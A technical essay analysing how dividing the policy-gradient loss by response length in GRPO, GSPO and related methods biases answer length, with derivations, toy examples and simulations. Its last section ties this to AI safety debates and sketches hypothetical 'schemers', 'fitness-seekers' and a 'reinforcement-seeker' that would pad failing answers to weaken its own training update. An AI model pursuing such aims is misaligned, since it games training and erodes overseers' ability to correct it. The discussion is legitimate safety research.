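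| Model | Length, GSPO | Length, LUSPO | Accuracy, GSPO (%) | Accuracy, LUSPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | shrank in training | stayed long | 43.6 | 45.6 |

Removing the divisor made answers 51% longer in the first model and 63% longer in the second, whereas in Dr. GRPO's own runs it had kept answers shorter.

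The team attributes the difference to clipping. They allowed $s_i$ to fall 0.002 below 1 and to rise 0.0025 above it. Training pushes $s_i$ down for wrong answers, so they reach their bound sooner than right answers do, and more of them drop out of the update. The remaining answers are mostly right, and dividing by length favours the short ones among the right answers. This explanation fits the length curves, but the paper doesn't report how many answers of each kind the clipping removed.

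By this explanation, GRPO should be much less sensitive to the divisor, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. Liu, Yin and colleagues make the same argument. The four-answer example supports it for the overall average length at the first update, but not for right and wrong answers taken separately. The paper has no GRPO run that changes only the divisor, so only the argument supports its claim that the effect is small. Liu, Yin and colleagues also claim that high accuracy leads to shorter answers and low accuracy to longer ones. That doesn't follow for GRPO, because the positive and negative advantages in a group cancel at any accuracy. It could follow for GSPO once clipping has upset that balance.

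The paper compares GRPO with GSPO directly on the image model, changing only the loss. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. Both algorithms divide by length, so that division alone cannot determine whether answers grow or shrink.

The algorithm alone doesn't determine whether answers get longer or shorter during training. GSPO shortened the image model's answers when it trained on ViRL39K, but lengthened them when the team added the DAPO-17k problems, each with a blank image attached. The team attributed this to the added problems needing more reasoning. With either set of training data, LUSPO's different divisor led to longer answers than GSPO's. In the mixed run, LUSPO's average accuracy was also higher, at 45.9% against 43.6%.

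Some of the accuracy gains are large, including 17 points on AIME 2025 for the 30-billion-parameter model. The team credits the longer answers, which give the model more room to explore. But weighting tokens equally also changes how much the model learns from each answer, and the runs don't separate the two effects. The paper gives one score for each setting.

### Listing hundreds of objects

*Falcon Perception-HD* has the cleanest comparison under GRPO, because both runs divide by the standard deviation and differ only in the length divisor. The model has 0.6 billion parameters and outlines every object in an image that matches a phrase, so a longer output usually means a longer list of objects. The table gives F1 scores by the number of objects in the scene. F1 is out of 100 and drops when the model misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

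| Training | 50–100 | 100–200 | 200–300 | Over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Per-response mean | 80.6 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 61.2 |
| Fixed divisor | 80.2 | 80.4 | 74.5 | 69.8 |

The fixed divisor scores 8.6 points higher than the per-response mean in the most crowded scenes, which fits the paper's argument that the per-response mean discourages long lists. But the per-response mean scores 4.2 points higher in scenes of 200 to 300 objects, where a push toward short lists should also hurt. It also improves on the original model in the most crowded scenes. The paper doesn't report how many objects the model listed under each rule, so the scores are the only basis for inferring that the lists got shorter.

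The argument also holds only if shorter outputs earned higher rewards early in training. Here the reward subtracts 1 for each missed object and 0.3 for each false one. In a scene with 300 objects, an output that finds 200 and stops scores −100. One that finds 210 and then adds 100 duplicates scores −90 − 30 = −120, so the shorter output gets the higher advantage. Duplicates were common at the start, when about 35% of the masks the original model drew were redundant unless a filter removed them. Once training has removed the duplicates, the longer list scores higher, and the push toward short lists should reverse. Another part of the paper also describes early stopping as scoring below the rest of its group. The divisor could therefore shorten lists at one stage of a run but not at another.

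Another difficulty with the size of the effect is that the training runs capped outputs at 1,856 new tokens. The outputs of more than 30,000 tokens in the paper's argument therefore could not occur, although a short output could still be a tenth as long as a complete one.

### Right and wrong answers measured apart

*R²PO* (2026), which proposes a change to how models explore during training, compares answers after 100 steps of GRPO training with answers later in training, using the first 100 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Right answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew 5%, from 281 to 295. The paper calls this a "length explosion" and attributes it to the weak penalty per token, but it includes no training run with a different divisor. A hundred questions also yield few wrong answers, and the questions the model got wrong may have changed as it improved.

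*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tracks the relative difference in length between right and wrong answers throughout training. In its runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong answers were much longer than right ones under two of the methods, GRPO with the per-response mean and DRPO. This pattern follows from Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument, but R1-Zero's base model also showed it before any reinforcement learning. The divisor's effect is therefore how much more the difference grows under one rule than under another on the same questions.

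### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons combines changing only the divisor, repeating the training over several seeds, and measuring the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same question. An experiment that did all three would be feasible with a small model, though a few details would need care.

A controlled comparison would start every run from the same model and use the same questions, rewards of 1 and 0, and no format bonus or length penalty. One group of runs would use the per-response mean, one the batch token mean and one the fixed divisor, and all would treat the standard deviation the same way. The three rules produce gradients of different sizes, so one could look better just because it took larger steps. Choosing the learning rate separately for each rule, or scaling every update to the same size, would remove most of that difference. Each batch would get a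 single gradient step, so that clipping cannot remove more wrong answers than right ones, as it appears to do in GSPO.

In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that leaving cut-off answers out of the loss made answers shorter when the token limit was 8,000 and longer when it was 20,000. An experiment that changes only the averaging would therefore have to keep the same token limit and treat cut-off answers the same way throughout. It would also have to count those answers separately, since their full length is unknown.

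The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across seeds, the difference between two rules, each averaged over $n$ seeds, has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ points. Detecting a one-point difference at two standard errors then takes eight seeds per rule. Far fewer seeds would be enough to detect a difference in length as large as GSPO's.

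Measuring length within a question requires questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Mu and colleagues found that a model solved only 36 of the 500 problems in MATH500 between 20% and 80% of the time, along with 12 of the 30 in AIME 2024 and 87 of the 675 in OlympiadBench. The experiment would therefore need a large pool of fairly hard problems, selected with the starting model before training begins. With 64 answers to each problem, even a 20% success rate gives about a dozen right answers to average. The model will learn to solve some problems every time, so at each checkpoint the comparison should cover only problems that still have both right and wrong answers under all three rules.

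For each of those problems, the experiment would record the average length and the average $1/L$ of right and wrong answers separately. Whether the divisor makes answers longer or shorter overall depends on the $1/L$ averages. The results would support Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument if wrong answers to the same problem were longer under the per-response mean than under the fixed divisor. They would count against it if wrong answers were equally long under both, even if the overall average length rose. Repeating the experiment with GSPO's clipping would test the explanation for why removing the divisor under GSPO made answers longer.

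## Whether the length-divided update still raises expected reward

Dividing by length biases the update, but a biased update can still improve the model. A small enough step raises expected reward whenever its direction is less than 90 degrees from the gradient. Most of the runs described so far gained accuracy under the per-response mean. Schwab worked out when the length-divided update must stay within 90 degrees of the gradient, and found a simple case in which it does not.

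### The reward that training acts on

Write $L$ for the length of a response and $b$ for the baseline. Under the per-response mean, the average update for a question is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{L}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o \mid q)\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{L}\right] \quad (b \text{ held fixed}).$$

The equation follows from the same identity as the ordinary policy gradient, which holds for any number that depends only on the response. $(R-b)/L$ meets this condition because training code treats $b$ as a constant within each update.

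So each update acts as if the reward were $(1-b)/L$ for a right answer and $-b/L$ for a wrong one, which we call the effective reward. The four-answer example added effective rewards at each update, with a baseline of 0.5. A short right answer gets the highest effective reward, and a wrong answer is penalized less the longer it is.

### A baseline that pushes on length

The right-hand side splits into two parts:

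$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{L}\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{L}\right] - b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\right].$$

In an ordinary policy gradient, the baseline term is $b$ times the gradient of 1, which is zero, but dividing by length makes it $b$ times the gradient of the average inverse length. That average is higher when answers are shorter, so subtracting its gradient pushes the model toward longer answers, more strongly when $b$ is larger. The reward term pushes correct answers to be shorter. If success is unrelated to length and $b$ equals the question's average reward, the two effects cancel.

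The length-divided updates stop cancelling when the baseline is wrong. In the earlier model, which stops with probability 0.1 at each position, an answer of $L$ tokens contributes $1-0.1L$ to the gradient. The average of $(1-0.1L)/L$ is the average inverse length minus 0.1, or 0.256 − 0.1 = 0.156. Suppose a coin toss decides the reward, so the correct baseline is 0.5, but the code subtracts 0.7. The average update then changes the log-odds of stopping by (0.5 − 0.7) × 0.156 = −0.031, and the model learns to write longer answers with no gain in reward. Without the division by length, the same error would change nothing on average. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) identifies the same leftover term for methods that estimate the baseline separately.

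GRPO largely avoids this error because it averages rewards over answers to the same question. The error matters more for methods that sample one answer per question, such as NVIDIA's FlashREINFORCE, which subtracts an average over a batch of different questions. Answers to hard questions tend to score below that average, which pushes the model toward longer answers to them, while easy questions get a push toward shorter answers. Even a fixed bonus for every answer to a question would shorten those answers.

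### Three answers

A perfect baseline is not enough either. In Schwab's main example, a model answers one question with a wrong answer of 100 tokens (10% of the time), a right answer of one token (10%), or a right answer of 100 tokens (80%). Its accuracy is therefore 90%, and the baseline is exactly 0.9. The last two columns give the change in each answer's probability for a small step, in percentage points per unit of learning rate.

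| Answer | Probability | Effective reward | Length-divided update | Fixed divisor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | 10% | −0.009 | +0.031 | −0.015 |
| Right, 1 token | 10% | +0.1 | +0.140 | −0.005 |
| Right, 100 tokens | 80% | +0.001 | −0.171 | +0.019 |

The length-divided update makes failure more likely, even though the wrong answer is the only one with a negative effective reward. The model keeps one score per answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A gradient step changes each score by the answer's probability times the gap between its effective reward and the average. That average is 0.0099, nearly all of it from the short right answer. The long right answer is 0.0089 below the average and the wrong answer is 0.0189 below, but the model gives the long right answer eight times as often. Its score therefore drops by 0.0071, while the wrong answer's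 drops by only 0.0019. As a result, the long right answer loses probability and the wrong answer gains part of it.

Whether the update does harm depends on how much longer the long answers are than the short right one. With the long answers at 100 tokens, the update is an ordinary gradient step with a divisor of 100 plus an extra push on the short right answer. The ordinary step lowers the failure rate by 0.0146 points, and the extra push raises it by 0.00046 points for every unit by which the length ratio exceeds 1. The two effects cancel at a ratio of 1 + 0.0146/0.00046, or about 32.7, and below that the update still reduces failures. If the short right answer had 100 tokens, the other two would each need more than about 3,270 tokens for the update to raise the failure rate.

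The threshold changes with the probabilities, and many combinations of probabilities have none. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the probabilities of the wrong, short right and long right answers. The update can do harm only if $z^2 > x(1-x) + y(1-y)$, which requires the model to already give the long right answer more than half the time. Schwab also checked 1,176 combinations of probabilities, spaced evenly in steps of 2%. The update never raised the failure rate at length ratios of 10 or less. It did so in 3 combinations at a ratio of 20, in 156 (13%) at 100 and in 197 at 250. These shares don't measure how often the update does harm in real training, because real models do not visit the combinations evenly.

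### When the update must help

The length-divided update with an exact baseline can also be written as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{L}\right]\nabla J + \nabla\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\tfrac{1}{L}, R\right),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward. The first part is the ordinary gradient at a reduced size. The other part strengthens the link between being short and being right. Usually that does little harm, but in the three-answer example it moves probability out of the answer that keeps accuracy high.

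As the Balanced Aggregation case showed, the update keeps the direction of $\nabla J$ when all right answers share one length and all wrong answers share another. This holds however the model shares its weights. For example, if a quarter of the answers are right and have 1,000 tokens, and the rest are wrong and have 1,400, the update equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by 0.75/1,000 + 0.25/1,400, which is the same as dividing by about 1,077. If lengths vary slightly within each group, the update still raises expected reward as long as the distortion this causes is smaller than the part of the update proportional to $\nabla J$.

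Schwab's other guarantee allows any lengths but restricts the model and the type of update. A natural-gradient step measures its size by how much the answer probabilities change, whereas a plain gradient step measures it by how much the weights change. If the model can set the probability of every answer separately, the natural-gradient step changes each answer's log-probability by its effective reward minus the average. Right answers have positive effective rewards and wrong ones negative, so the wrong answers as a group must lose probability. For one question, the expected reward rises at the rate

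$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(R-J)^2}{L}\right],$$

which is never negative. In the three-answer example, the failure rate now falls by 0.189 points where the plain step raised it by 0.031. The four-answer example also used this kind of update, so its accuracy was bound to rise.

In a neural network, though, the same weights affect many answers at once. Suppose the model of the three answers has a single adjustable weight. Raising it by one unit adds 8 to the score of the long right answer, adds 1 to the score of the short right answer, and subtracts 9 from the score of the wrong answer. This improves accuracy, but it also makes the short right answer rarer, since its score rises by less than the probability-weighted average of 5.6. Because the short right answer has a hundred times the effective reward of the long one, the length-divided update lowers the weight, and the model fails more often.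 A natural-gradient step doesn't help, since with only one weight it can change the size of the step but not its sign.

Random outcomes break the guarantee in a different way. Schwab describes a set of requests in which three quarters always succeed. On the remaining quarter, the model chooses equally often between a ten-step action that succeeds 25% of the time and a one-step action that succeeds 50% of the time. The average reward over all requests is 0.844. Subtracting this average from each action's success rate and dividing by its length gives effective rewards of −0.059 for the ten-step action and −0.344 for the one-step action. The one-step action gets the larger penalty, even though it succeeds more often, because its penalty is not divided by ten. As a result, even a natural-gradient step with full control over the choice of action lowers the expected reward. Subtracting the request's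 own average of 0.375 instead would avoid the problem, since the effective rewards would be −0.0125 and +0.125.

### No single quantity to climb

An ordinary policy-gradient step follows the gradient of one fixed quantity, the expected reward. A length-divided step follows the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)/L]$, but the baseline $b$ changes as the model improves, so the next step follows the gradient of a slightly different quantity. Schwab shows that, outside special cases, the length-divided update is not the gradient of any single quantity.

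Suppose some wrong answers to a question have 200 tokens and others 2,000. At an accuracy of 20%, moving 10% of the probability from the short wrong answers to the long ones raises the expected effective reward by 0.00009. At 80%, the same move raises it by 0.00036, because the baseline rises with accuracy, and the penalty for a wrong answer rises with the baseline. Now suppose the model goes from 20% to 80% accuracy, makes this move, returns to 20% and reverses the move. If each change in accuracy only swaps right and wrong answers of the same length, the gain from raising accuracy equals the loss from lowering it. The model ends where it began, but the gains and losses add up to +0.00027. They would add up to zero for any quantity that depended only on the model's current state.

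The exceptions are models in which the gradient of the expected reward and the gradient of the average inverse length always lie along the same line. For one question and a model that controls every answer separately, this happens if all right answers share one length and all wrong answers share another, which is the case where the update must help. It also happens, trivially, when every answer gets the same reward.

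*TIC-GRPO* (Pang, Luo and Jin, 2025) met a related obstacle in trying to prove that training converges. Such proofs usually show that the gradient of expected reward shrinks toward zero, on average, as the number of steps grows. The paper's bound for GRPO contains an extra term, the variance of response length divided by its mean and multiplied by the maximum length. That term does not shrink with more steps, larger batches or more answers per question, and it is absent from the paper's bounds for updates that divide by the maximum length. Schwab's analysis agrees about batch size, finding that a larger batch reduces the noise around the average update but does not change its direction. The bound in *TIC-GRPO* is only an upper limit, however, so it does not show that training stalls. It is also pessimistic, because it counts every difference in length, including differences between right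 and wrong answers that leave the direction of the update unchanged.

### A baseline weighted by length

A different baseline gives the update a fixed target again. Replace the average reward with an average in which each response counts in proportion to $1/L$:

$$b_w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R/L]}{\mathbb{E}[1/L]}, \qquad \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{L}\right] - b_w\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\right]\nabla b_w.$$

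The right-hand equation is the quotient rule for derivatives. Each step now follows the gradient of $b_w$ upward, where $b_w$ is accuracy with extra weight on short answers. In the three-answer example, $b_w$ is 0.991, and the length-divided update with this baseline lowers the failure rate by 0.010 points. Zhang arrives at the same kind of average through regression. When each response's squared error is weighted by $1/L$, the best-fitting intercept is an average with those weights, and an ordinary average would leave an error.

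But a model with a higher $b_w$ can be less accurate. A model that always writes 100 tokens and is right 90% of the time has a $b_w$ of 0.90. Another model gives a correct one-token answer half the time and a wrong 100-token answer the other half, so its accuracy is 50% but its $b_w$ is 0.99. Training to raise $b_w$ would favor the second model. In practice the code must also estimate $b_w$ from the batch, and estimating this ratio from the same responses it is applied to adds a small error.

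Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, has used a baseline with a similar name since its SWE-1.6 model. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), its announcement of a later coding model, reports that this "length-weighted reward baseline" made training significantly more stable. Schwab cites it as a way to reduce noise, which is a different purpose from restoring a fixed target and can call for the opposite weights. If the noise in a response's gradient grows in proportion to its length, as He and colleagues measured, the baseline that reduces noise most for an update without length division is $\mathbb{E}[RL]/\mathbb{E}[L]$, which gives long responses more weight.

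The choice of average can make a large difference. Suppose half the answers are right and have 1,000 tokens each, and the other half are wrong and have 3,000 each. The plain average reward is 0.5, the average weighted by $1/L$ is 0.75, and the average weighted by $L$ is 0.25. So the stability that Cognition reports is not evidence for Schwab's version. SWE-2's reward also subtracts a penalty proportional to the cost of each attempt, which encourages shorter answers independently of the averaging.

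### A simulated training run

Schwab then followed training over many steps in a small artificial task with nine adjustable parameters. At the start of each attempt, the model chooses among three branches. One finishes in a single step with full reward. The other two take 50, 100 or 150 steps, depending on the type of request, and each requires two more choices. One of these long branches earns little whatever the model chooses, while the other can earn anything from a low to a full reward. Much like in the three-answer example, the model begins by taking the better long branch 80% of the time and each of the other two branches 10% of the time. Its initial average reward is 0.855.

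In every run, the model trained on 8,192 attempts. The main comparison was between the ordinary update and the length-divided one, with step sizes scaled so that both updates were equally large at the start. The table gives averages over 32 random seeds, with 32 attempts per batch.

| Learning rate | Change after 512 attempts, ordinary | Change after 512 attempts, length-divided | Final reward, ordinary | Final reward, length-divided |
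|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | +0.012 | −0.002 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| Standard | +0.021 | −0.004 | 0.955 | 0.971 |
| Double | +0.036 | −0.004 | 0.972 | 0.982 |

At all three learning rates, the length-divided update first lost reward, then recovered and finished ahead. Using the exact average reward of each request type as its baseline made almost no difference. When Schwab set every path to the same length, the ordinary and length-divided runs gave the same results, so the early loss comes from the varying divisor.

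The late lead is harder to interpret. The one-step branch always earns full reward in this task, so a preference for short attempts eventually raises reward. As the model takes that branch more often, the average of $1/L$ also rises, and the length-divided steps can grow. The ordinary update with a doubled learning rate finished at 0.972, about the same as the length-divided update at the standard rate. Schwab claims no general advantage for either.

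### From toy models to large networks

The effective reward $(R-b)/L$ is the same for a large language model, because the derivation makes no assumption about the network. The identity is exact for the first gradient step on fresh responses. The toy models cannot show how this effective reward changes the probability of whole answers in a real network.

In Schwab's simulation, the extra steps on a long path are forced moves that contribute nothing to the gradient. A language model makes a real choice at every token, so a long answer has more tokens that contribute. This offsets some of the division by length, and the threshold of 32.7 may be much higher in a real model. Shared weights could lower it, as the one-weight example shows. Large-scale training also uses optimizers that rescale each weight's gradient and add momentum, so the updates may follow neither direction that Schwab analyses.

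Accuracy usually rises over a whole run of ordinary GRPO, which is some reassurance, but it is weaker evidence about short stretches. The average reward in the simulation dropped by at most about half a percentage point, and a dip that small would be hard to see in a real model's accuracy curve.

A direct check would estimate the gradient of expected reward and test whether the length-divided update points the same way. Using the same responses for both estimates makes the update look better than it is. In the three-answer example, the true result is negative, but this shortcut gives a positive result on average for every batch of 2 to 49 responses. Schwab proposes an estimate that multiplies terms from different responses, which removes the error but leaves a lot of noise. It gets the sign right in that example 75% of the time with 32 responses and 95% of the time with 512. It also needs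 a separate gradient for each response, which takes a lot of computation for a large model, and Schwab has tried it only on the three-answer example.

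## What the finding shows about reward and reinforcement

The checker gives short and long wrong answers the same score of 0, but the per-response mean then weakens them by different amounts. This mismatch between the score and the update is relevant to a debate among AI safety researchers about what reward does to a trained system and whether the system comes to want reward.

### Reward as a multiplier

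In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner rejects the idea that reward is the trained system's goal for methods like PPO, which adjust a policy's probabilities directly. GRPO belongs to the same family. The idea is natural because textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it collects a lot of reward and would also reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

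One of Turner's examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press changes the robot's network while it is processing trash and arm movements, so the change strengthens the computations that find trash and pick it up. Turner argues that even if the robot later learns how the button works, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because no press has ever strengthened a plan to get the button pressed.

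Turner argues, against a common objection, that training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward. In one example, an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, which is the only red object around, so training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for earning reward. Evolution likewise selected for passing on genes without producing animals that aim to do so.

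Turner thinks trained agents will probably not value reward above all else, though he says this may depend on the algorithm. He is more confident that reward does not measure how good an outcome is. In his view, reward only determines what each update strengthens and by how much, in any algorithm that computes updates from reward. The length finding is mainly relevant to this claim about updates.

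Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes the same point in simpler terms. The model acts, the training code scores the actions afterwards, and gradient descent changes the model's weights. The model never receives the score. Ringer compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually the breeder has dogs that sit, even though none was ever given a treat.

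The averaging rule acts as a second, unintended filter. Suppose the breeder kills every short-legged dog that refuses to sit but only one in ten of the long-legged ones. After a few generations, the dogs that still refuse will mostly have long legs, even though the breeder judged them only on sitting.

Ringer suggests rewriting sentences in which a model acts "to get reward" in terms of selection. For example, "The model pads its wrong answers to avoid punishment" becomes "training lowers each token's probability less in a long wrong answer than in a short one". The second version describes the mechanism without attributing an aim to the model, since the length studies have no evidence of one.

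Critics have mostly disputed how many algorithms Turner's argument covers. The online post *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) contrasts it with the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and calls for proofs or experiments to settle the matter. An algorithm that searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward is designed to optimize for reward. GRPO does no such search, so the length finding concerns the kind of algorithm Turner had in mind.

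### One checker, two divisors

Two training runs can share the same starting model, questions, checker and baseline, and differ only in what the loss is divided by. If their policies then differ by more than a change of random seed would explain, the reward function alone does not determine what a model learns.

The GSPO runs come closest to this design. Under one checker, removing the division by length made the answers of both text models more than 50% longer. Each setting seems to have had a single run, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be seed noise. The effect is the opposite of the one Liu and colleagues reported for Dr. GRPO, but the argument requires only a difference, in either direction.

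The divisor changes how strongly training acts on one answer relative to another that received the same reward. The resulting difference between runs with different divisors can remain even after both reach the highest possible reward. The learning rate also affects what a model learns, but it doesn't prompt the same conclusions about reward because changing it scales every answer's contribution to an update equally.

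The four-answer example shows how. Let it train to the end in small steps, with the baseline recomputed at each update. Write $P$ for the running total of $1-b$ and $N$ for the running total of $b$. Under the per-response mean, a right answer of length $L$ has then gained $P/L$ in log-probability before rescaling, and a wrong one has lost $N/L$. The ratio of $1-b$ to $b$ is the ratio of wrong to right probability, so

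$$\frac{dP}{dN} = \frac{e^{-N/200} + e^{-N/2000}}{e^{P/200} + e^{P/2000}}.$$

As training continues, $N$ grows without limit and the probability of wrong answers approaches zero. Integrating both sides gives $200e^{P/200} + 2000e^{P/2000} = 4400$, so $P$ levels off at about 450. By then the short right answer has gained 2.25 and the long one about 0.22, so the short one has 88% of the probability. The average answer has about 410 tokens.

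With a fixed divisor, the two right answers gain equally at every step, so each ends with 50% and the average is 1,100 tokens. Both models are now right every time. The reward depends only on accuracy, so all policies that are always right earn the same reward. Here the divisor determined which of those policies each model learned.

### How a long failure gains ground

With the per-response mean, long failures get a reward of 0, and the update lowers their probability. They still become more likely relative to short failures, because the update lowers the probability of short failures more.

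In the four-answer example, the long wrong answer fell from 25% to 18% while its share of the wrong answers rose. With other starting probabilities, a long wrong answer can become more common overall. Suppose a model gives a right answer of 1,000 tokens 10% of the time, a wrong answer of 200 tokens 60% of the time, and a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens 30% of the time. The baseline is 0.1. The last column is the change in log-probability per unit of learning rate, after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

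| Answer | Probability | Push from the update | Change after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 10% | +0.0009 | +0.001125 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | 60% | −0.0005 | −0.000275 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 30% | −0.00005 | +0.000175 |

The long wrong answer becomes more likely even though it gets a negative push. The short wrong answer loses probability, and most of it goes to the right answer, but some goes to the long wrong answer. With a fixed divisor, the two wrong answers would lose the same fraction of their probability.

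### Calling $(R-b)/L$ the reward

A sceptic can object to the argument by redefining the reward as whatever number multiplies the gradient. That number is $(R-b)/L$ under the per-response mean and $(R-b)/C$ under a fixed divisor. By this definition, the two runs had different reward functions, so it is no surprise that they learned different things.

The first gradient step of each batch supports this reply, because it is exactly the step that the effective reward $(R-b)/L$ would produce. Developers also put length into the reward on purpose, as DAPO does with its penalty on very long answers, so it is plausible to treat the divisor as a length-dependent reward.

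The problem is that $(R-b)/L$ depends on the model's success rate as well as on the question and the answer. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens has an effective reward of −0.00005 when the model gets the question right 10% of the time and −0.00045 when the success rate is 90%, even though the text and the checker are the same. Under GRPO, the effective reward also depends on how many of the other sampled answers happened to be right.

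Ordinary training also has a moving baseline, but there it does not affect the average update. The appendix of *TSBPO* illustrates the difference with what amounts to a model that writes either one token or two and always gets a reward of 0. Let $q$ be the probability of writing two tokens. Without dividing by length, the average update is zero for any baseline $b$. With the division, it is $(b/2)\nabla q$, which makes the longer response more likely when $b$ is positive, even though both responses get the same reward.

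Letting the reward depend on the model's current state would give each step its own reward, but the steps together would not in general maximise anything, because Schwab showed that the length-divided update is in general not the gradient of any single quantity. This redefinition does work if the code uses the baseline weighted by inverse length, but training then increases a quantity other than accuracy.

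The factor $1/L$ has a different effect under another update rule. Zhang analyses a regression-style objective that trains the model to match a target policy, using a squared error for each response. Dividing each response's loss by its length leaves the target unchanged, because a model that matches the target everywhere has zero loss whatever the weights. The weights matter only when the model cannot match the target everywhere. An error of a given size then counts ten times as much on a response of 100 tokens as on one of 1,000, so the model fits the short response more closely. If $1/L$ were simply part of the reward, it would change the target here too.

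Even where the redefinition works, accepting it means accepting most of Turner's claim about updates. Finding this "true reward" requires reading the loss code, including how it handles clipping, because the checker's output alone does not determine it. Under GSPO, for example, the multiplier drops to zero once an answer's probability has moved past the clipping bound, whatever the checker returned.

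### A slip with a known fix

Another reply is that the argument is correct but trivial. Liu and colleagues suggested that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless. On this view, the length bias is a one-line bug that Dr. GRPO fixes, and we learn little about reinforcement learning from it.

The word "slip" doesn't fit GRPO, since its published formula contains $1/|o_i|$ and the code follows it. It fits the five PPO codebases better, because their code departed from the formula. Verma credits Dr. GRPO with finding and removing the length bias, but the fix has a drawback, since Ding and colleagues proved that no length-based weight can both keep the gradient unbiased and give every response an equal contribution.

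The reply is partly right, because dividing by a fixed number gives an update that follows the gradient of expected reward on average, so this particular bias can be removed. The length finding is also not evidence that other design choices in training code have effects of similar size.

Even with the correction, the reward function alone does not determine answer length. Han and colleagues showed that GRPO with an unbiased update still strengthens whatever link between length and correctness the model's own samples contain. If two starting models are trained with the same checker and the same fixed divisor, one could therefore learn to write longer answers and the other shorter ones. Policies that are always right also still earn equal reward, so which one training reaches under an unbiased rule depends on the starting model and chance.

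The bias went unnoticed because it does not show in the reward curve. A failure scores 0 at any length. A developer who monitors only reward would also miss any other factor between the checker's score and the weight update that leaves reward unchanged.

### What training selects and what a model aims at

None of this shows what the trained model wants, if it wants anything. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) offer a way to separate that question from the question of what training reinforces. They treat a model's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the network that affect its actions in some contexts. A pattern gains influence when training strengthens it because of the actions it leads to. They predict how much influence a pattern will gain by drawing a causal graph from actions to consequences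 and seeing how far the pattern's actions lead to its own selection.

Models with very different motivations can do equally well in training. Some, which Mallen and Shlegeris call "fitness-seekers", aim at being selected or at something close to it, such as reward. "Schemers" aim at something that being selected would help them reach later, such as long-term power. Others have a mix of narrower drives and habits that happen to produce the same behaviour during training. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect training to stop well short of the behaviour that selection most favours, so what a model learned in pretraining still matters.

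In the simplified graph, actions affect selection only through reward. The per-response mean adds a path from length to selection that bypasses reward. Mallen and Shlegeris allow for such effects by listing "quirks in RL algorithms" among the pressures they left out. But in another note they describe reinforcement as proportional to reward and add that the complexity of standard implementations "doesn't change the picture". It does change the picture for two failures of different length, which receive the same reward but different amounts of reinforcement.

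Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up by Mallen, comes closer to the length case. It distinguishes a model that seeks reward on the whole episode from one that seeks the return on each action, meaning the reward that follows that action. In most language model training, a single reward arrives at the end, so every token's return equals that reward and the two models behave identically. Mallen also describes the second model as seeking reinforcement, but return and reinforcement can differ under the per-response mean. Every token in a failed response has a return of 0 regardless of length, but the tokens in a longer failure are weakened less.

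Mallen's own example of such a quirk is clipping, which stops an action's probability from changing by more than a set amount per step, usually around 20%. Once the change reaches that limit, a higher return adds no reinforcement. A pattern that gave up a lot to get a very high return would therefore do worse in training than one that pursued reinforcement directly.

Some researchers believe that training shapes a model step by step, with each change depending on the patterns already present. Mallen and Shlegeris find this plausible and admit that strong dependence on existing patterns would make their graph much less useful. Answer length is a small, measurable example of this dependence. Under GRPO, the direction in which length changes at any moment depends on the lengths of the current right and wrong answers, which result from earlier updates.

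### Three models and one impossible question

Suppose three hypothetical models face a question that none of them can solve. A reward-seeker aims for a high score from the checker, regardless of how long its answers are. A reinforcement-seeker aims for the update to weaken its current behaviour as little as possible. A creature of habit has no aim that concerns training.

Plain GRPO would not distinguish the two averaging rules on a question with no right answers, because it makes no update there, so padding a failure would not reduce its penalty. Suppose instead that the training code subtracts the average reward over a batch of many questions, as FlashREINFORCE does, and that this average is 0.5. Under the per-response mean, each token of a 200-token failure gets a push of −0.0025, and each token of a 2,000-token failure gets −0.00025. With a fixed divisor of 2,000, every token gets −0.00025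 at either length.

The reward-seeker gets 0 whatever it writes, so it has no reason to pad under either rule. The reinforcement-seeker has a reason to pad only under the per-response mean, where padding cuts the push on each token to a tenth. To act on that reason, it would have to recognise that it is failing, believe it is in training, and know how the code averages the loss. It would also have to care about the push on each token. A model that cared about the probability of its whole answer might see little benefit in padding, since the smaller push would apply to more tokens.

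A model acting from habit doesn't need to know the averaging rule for that rule to change the length of its answers. Under the per-response mean, the average update on impossible questions makes stopping early less likely, so failed answers get longer over many updates. With a fixed divisor, the average update on these questions is zero, so failed answers stay about the same length.

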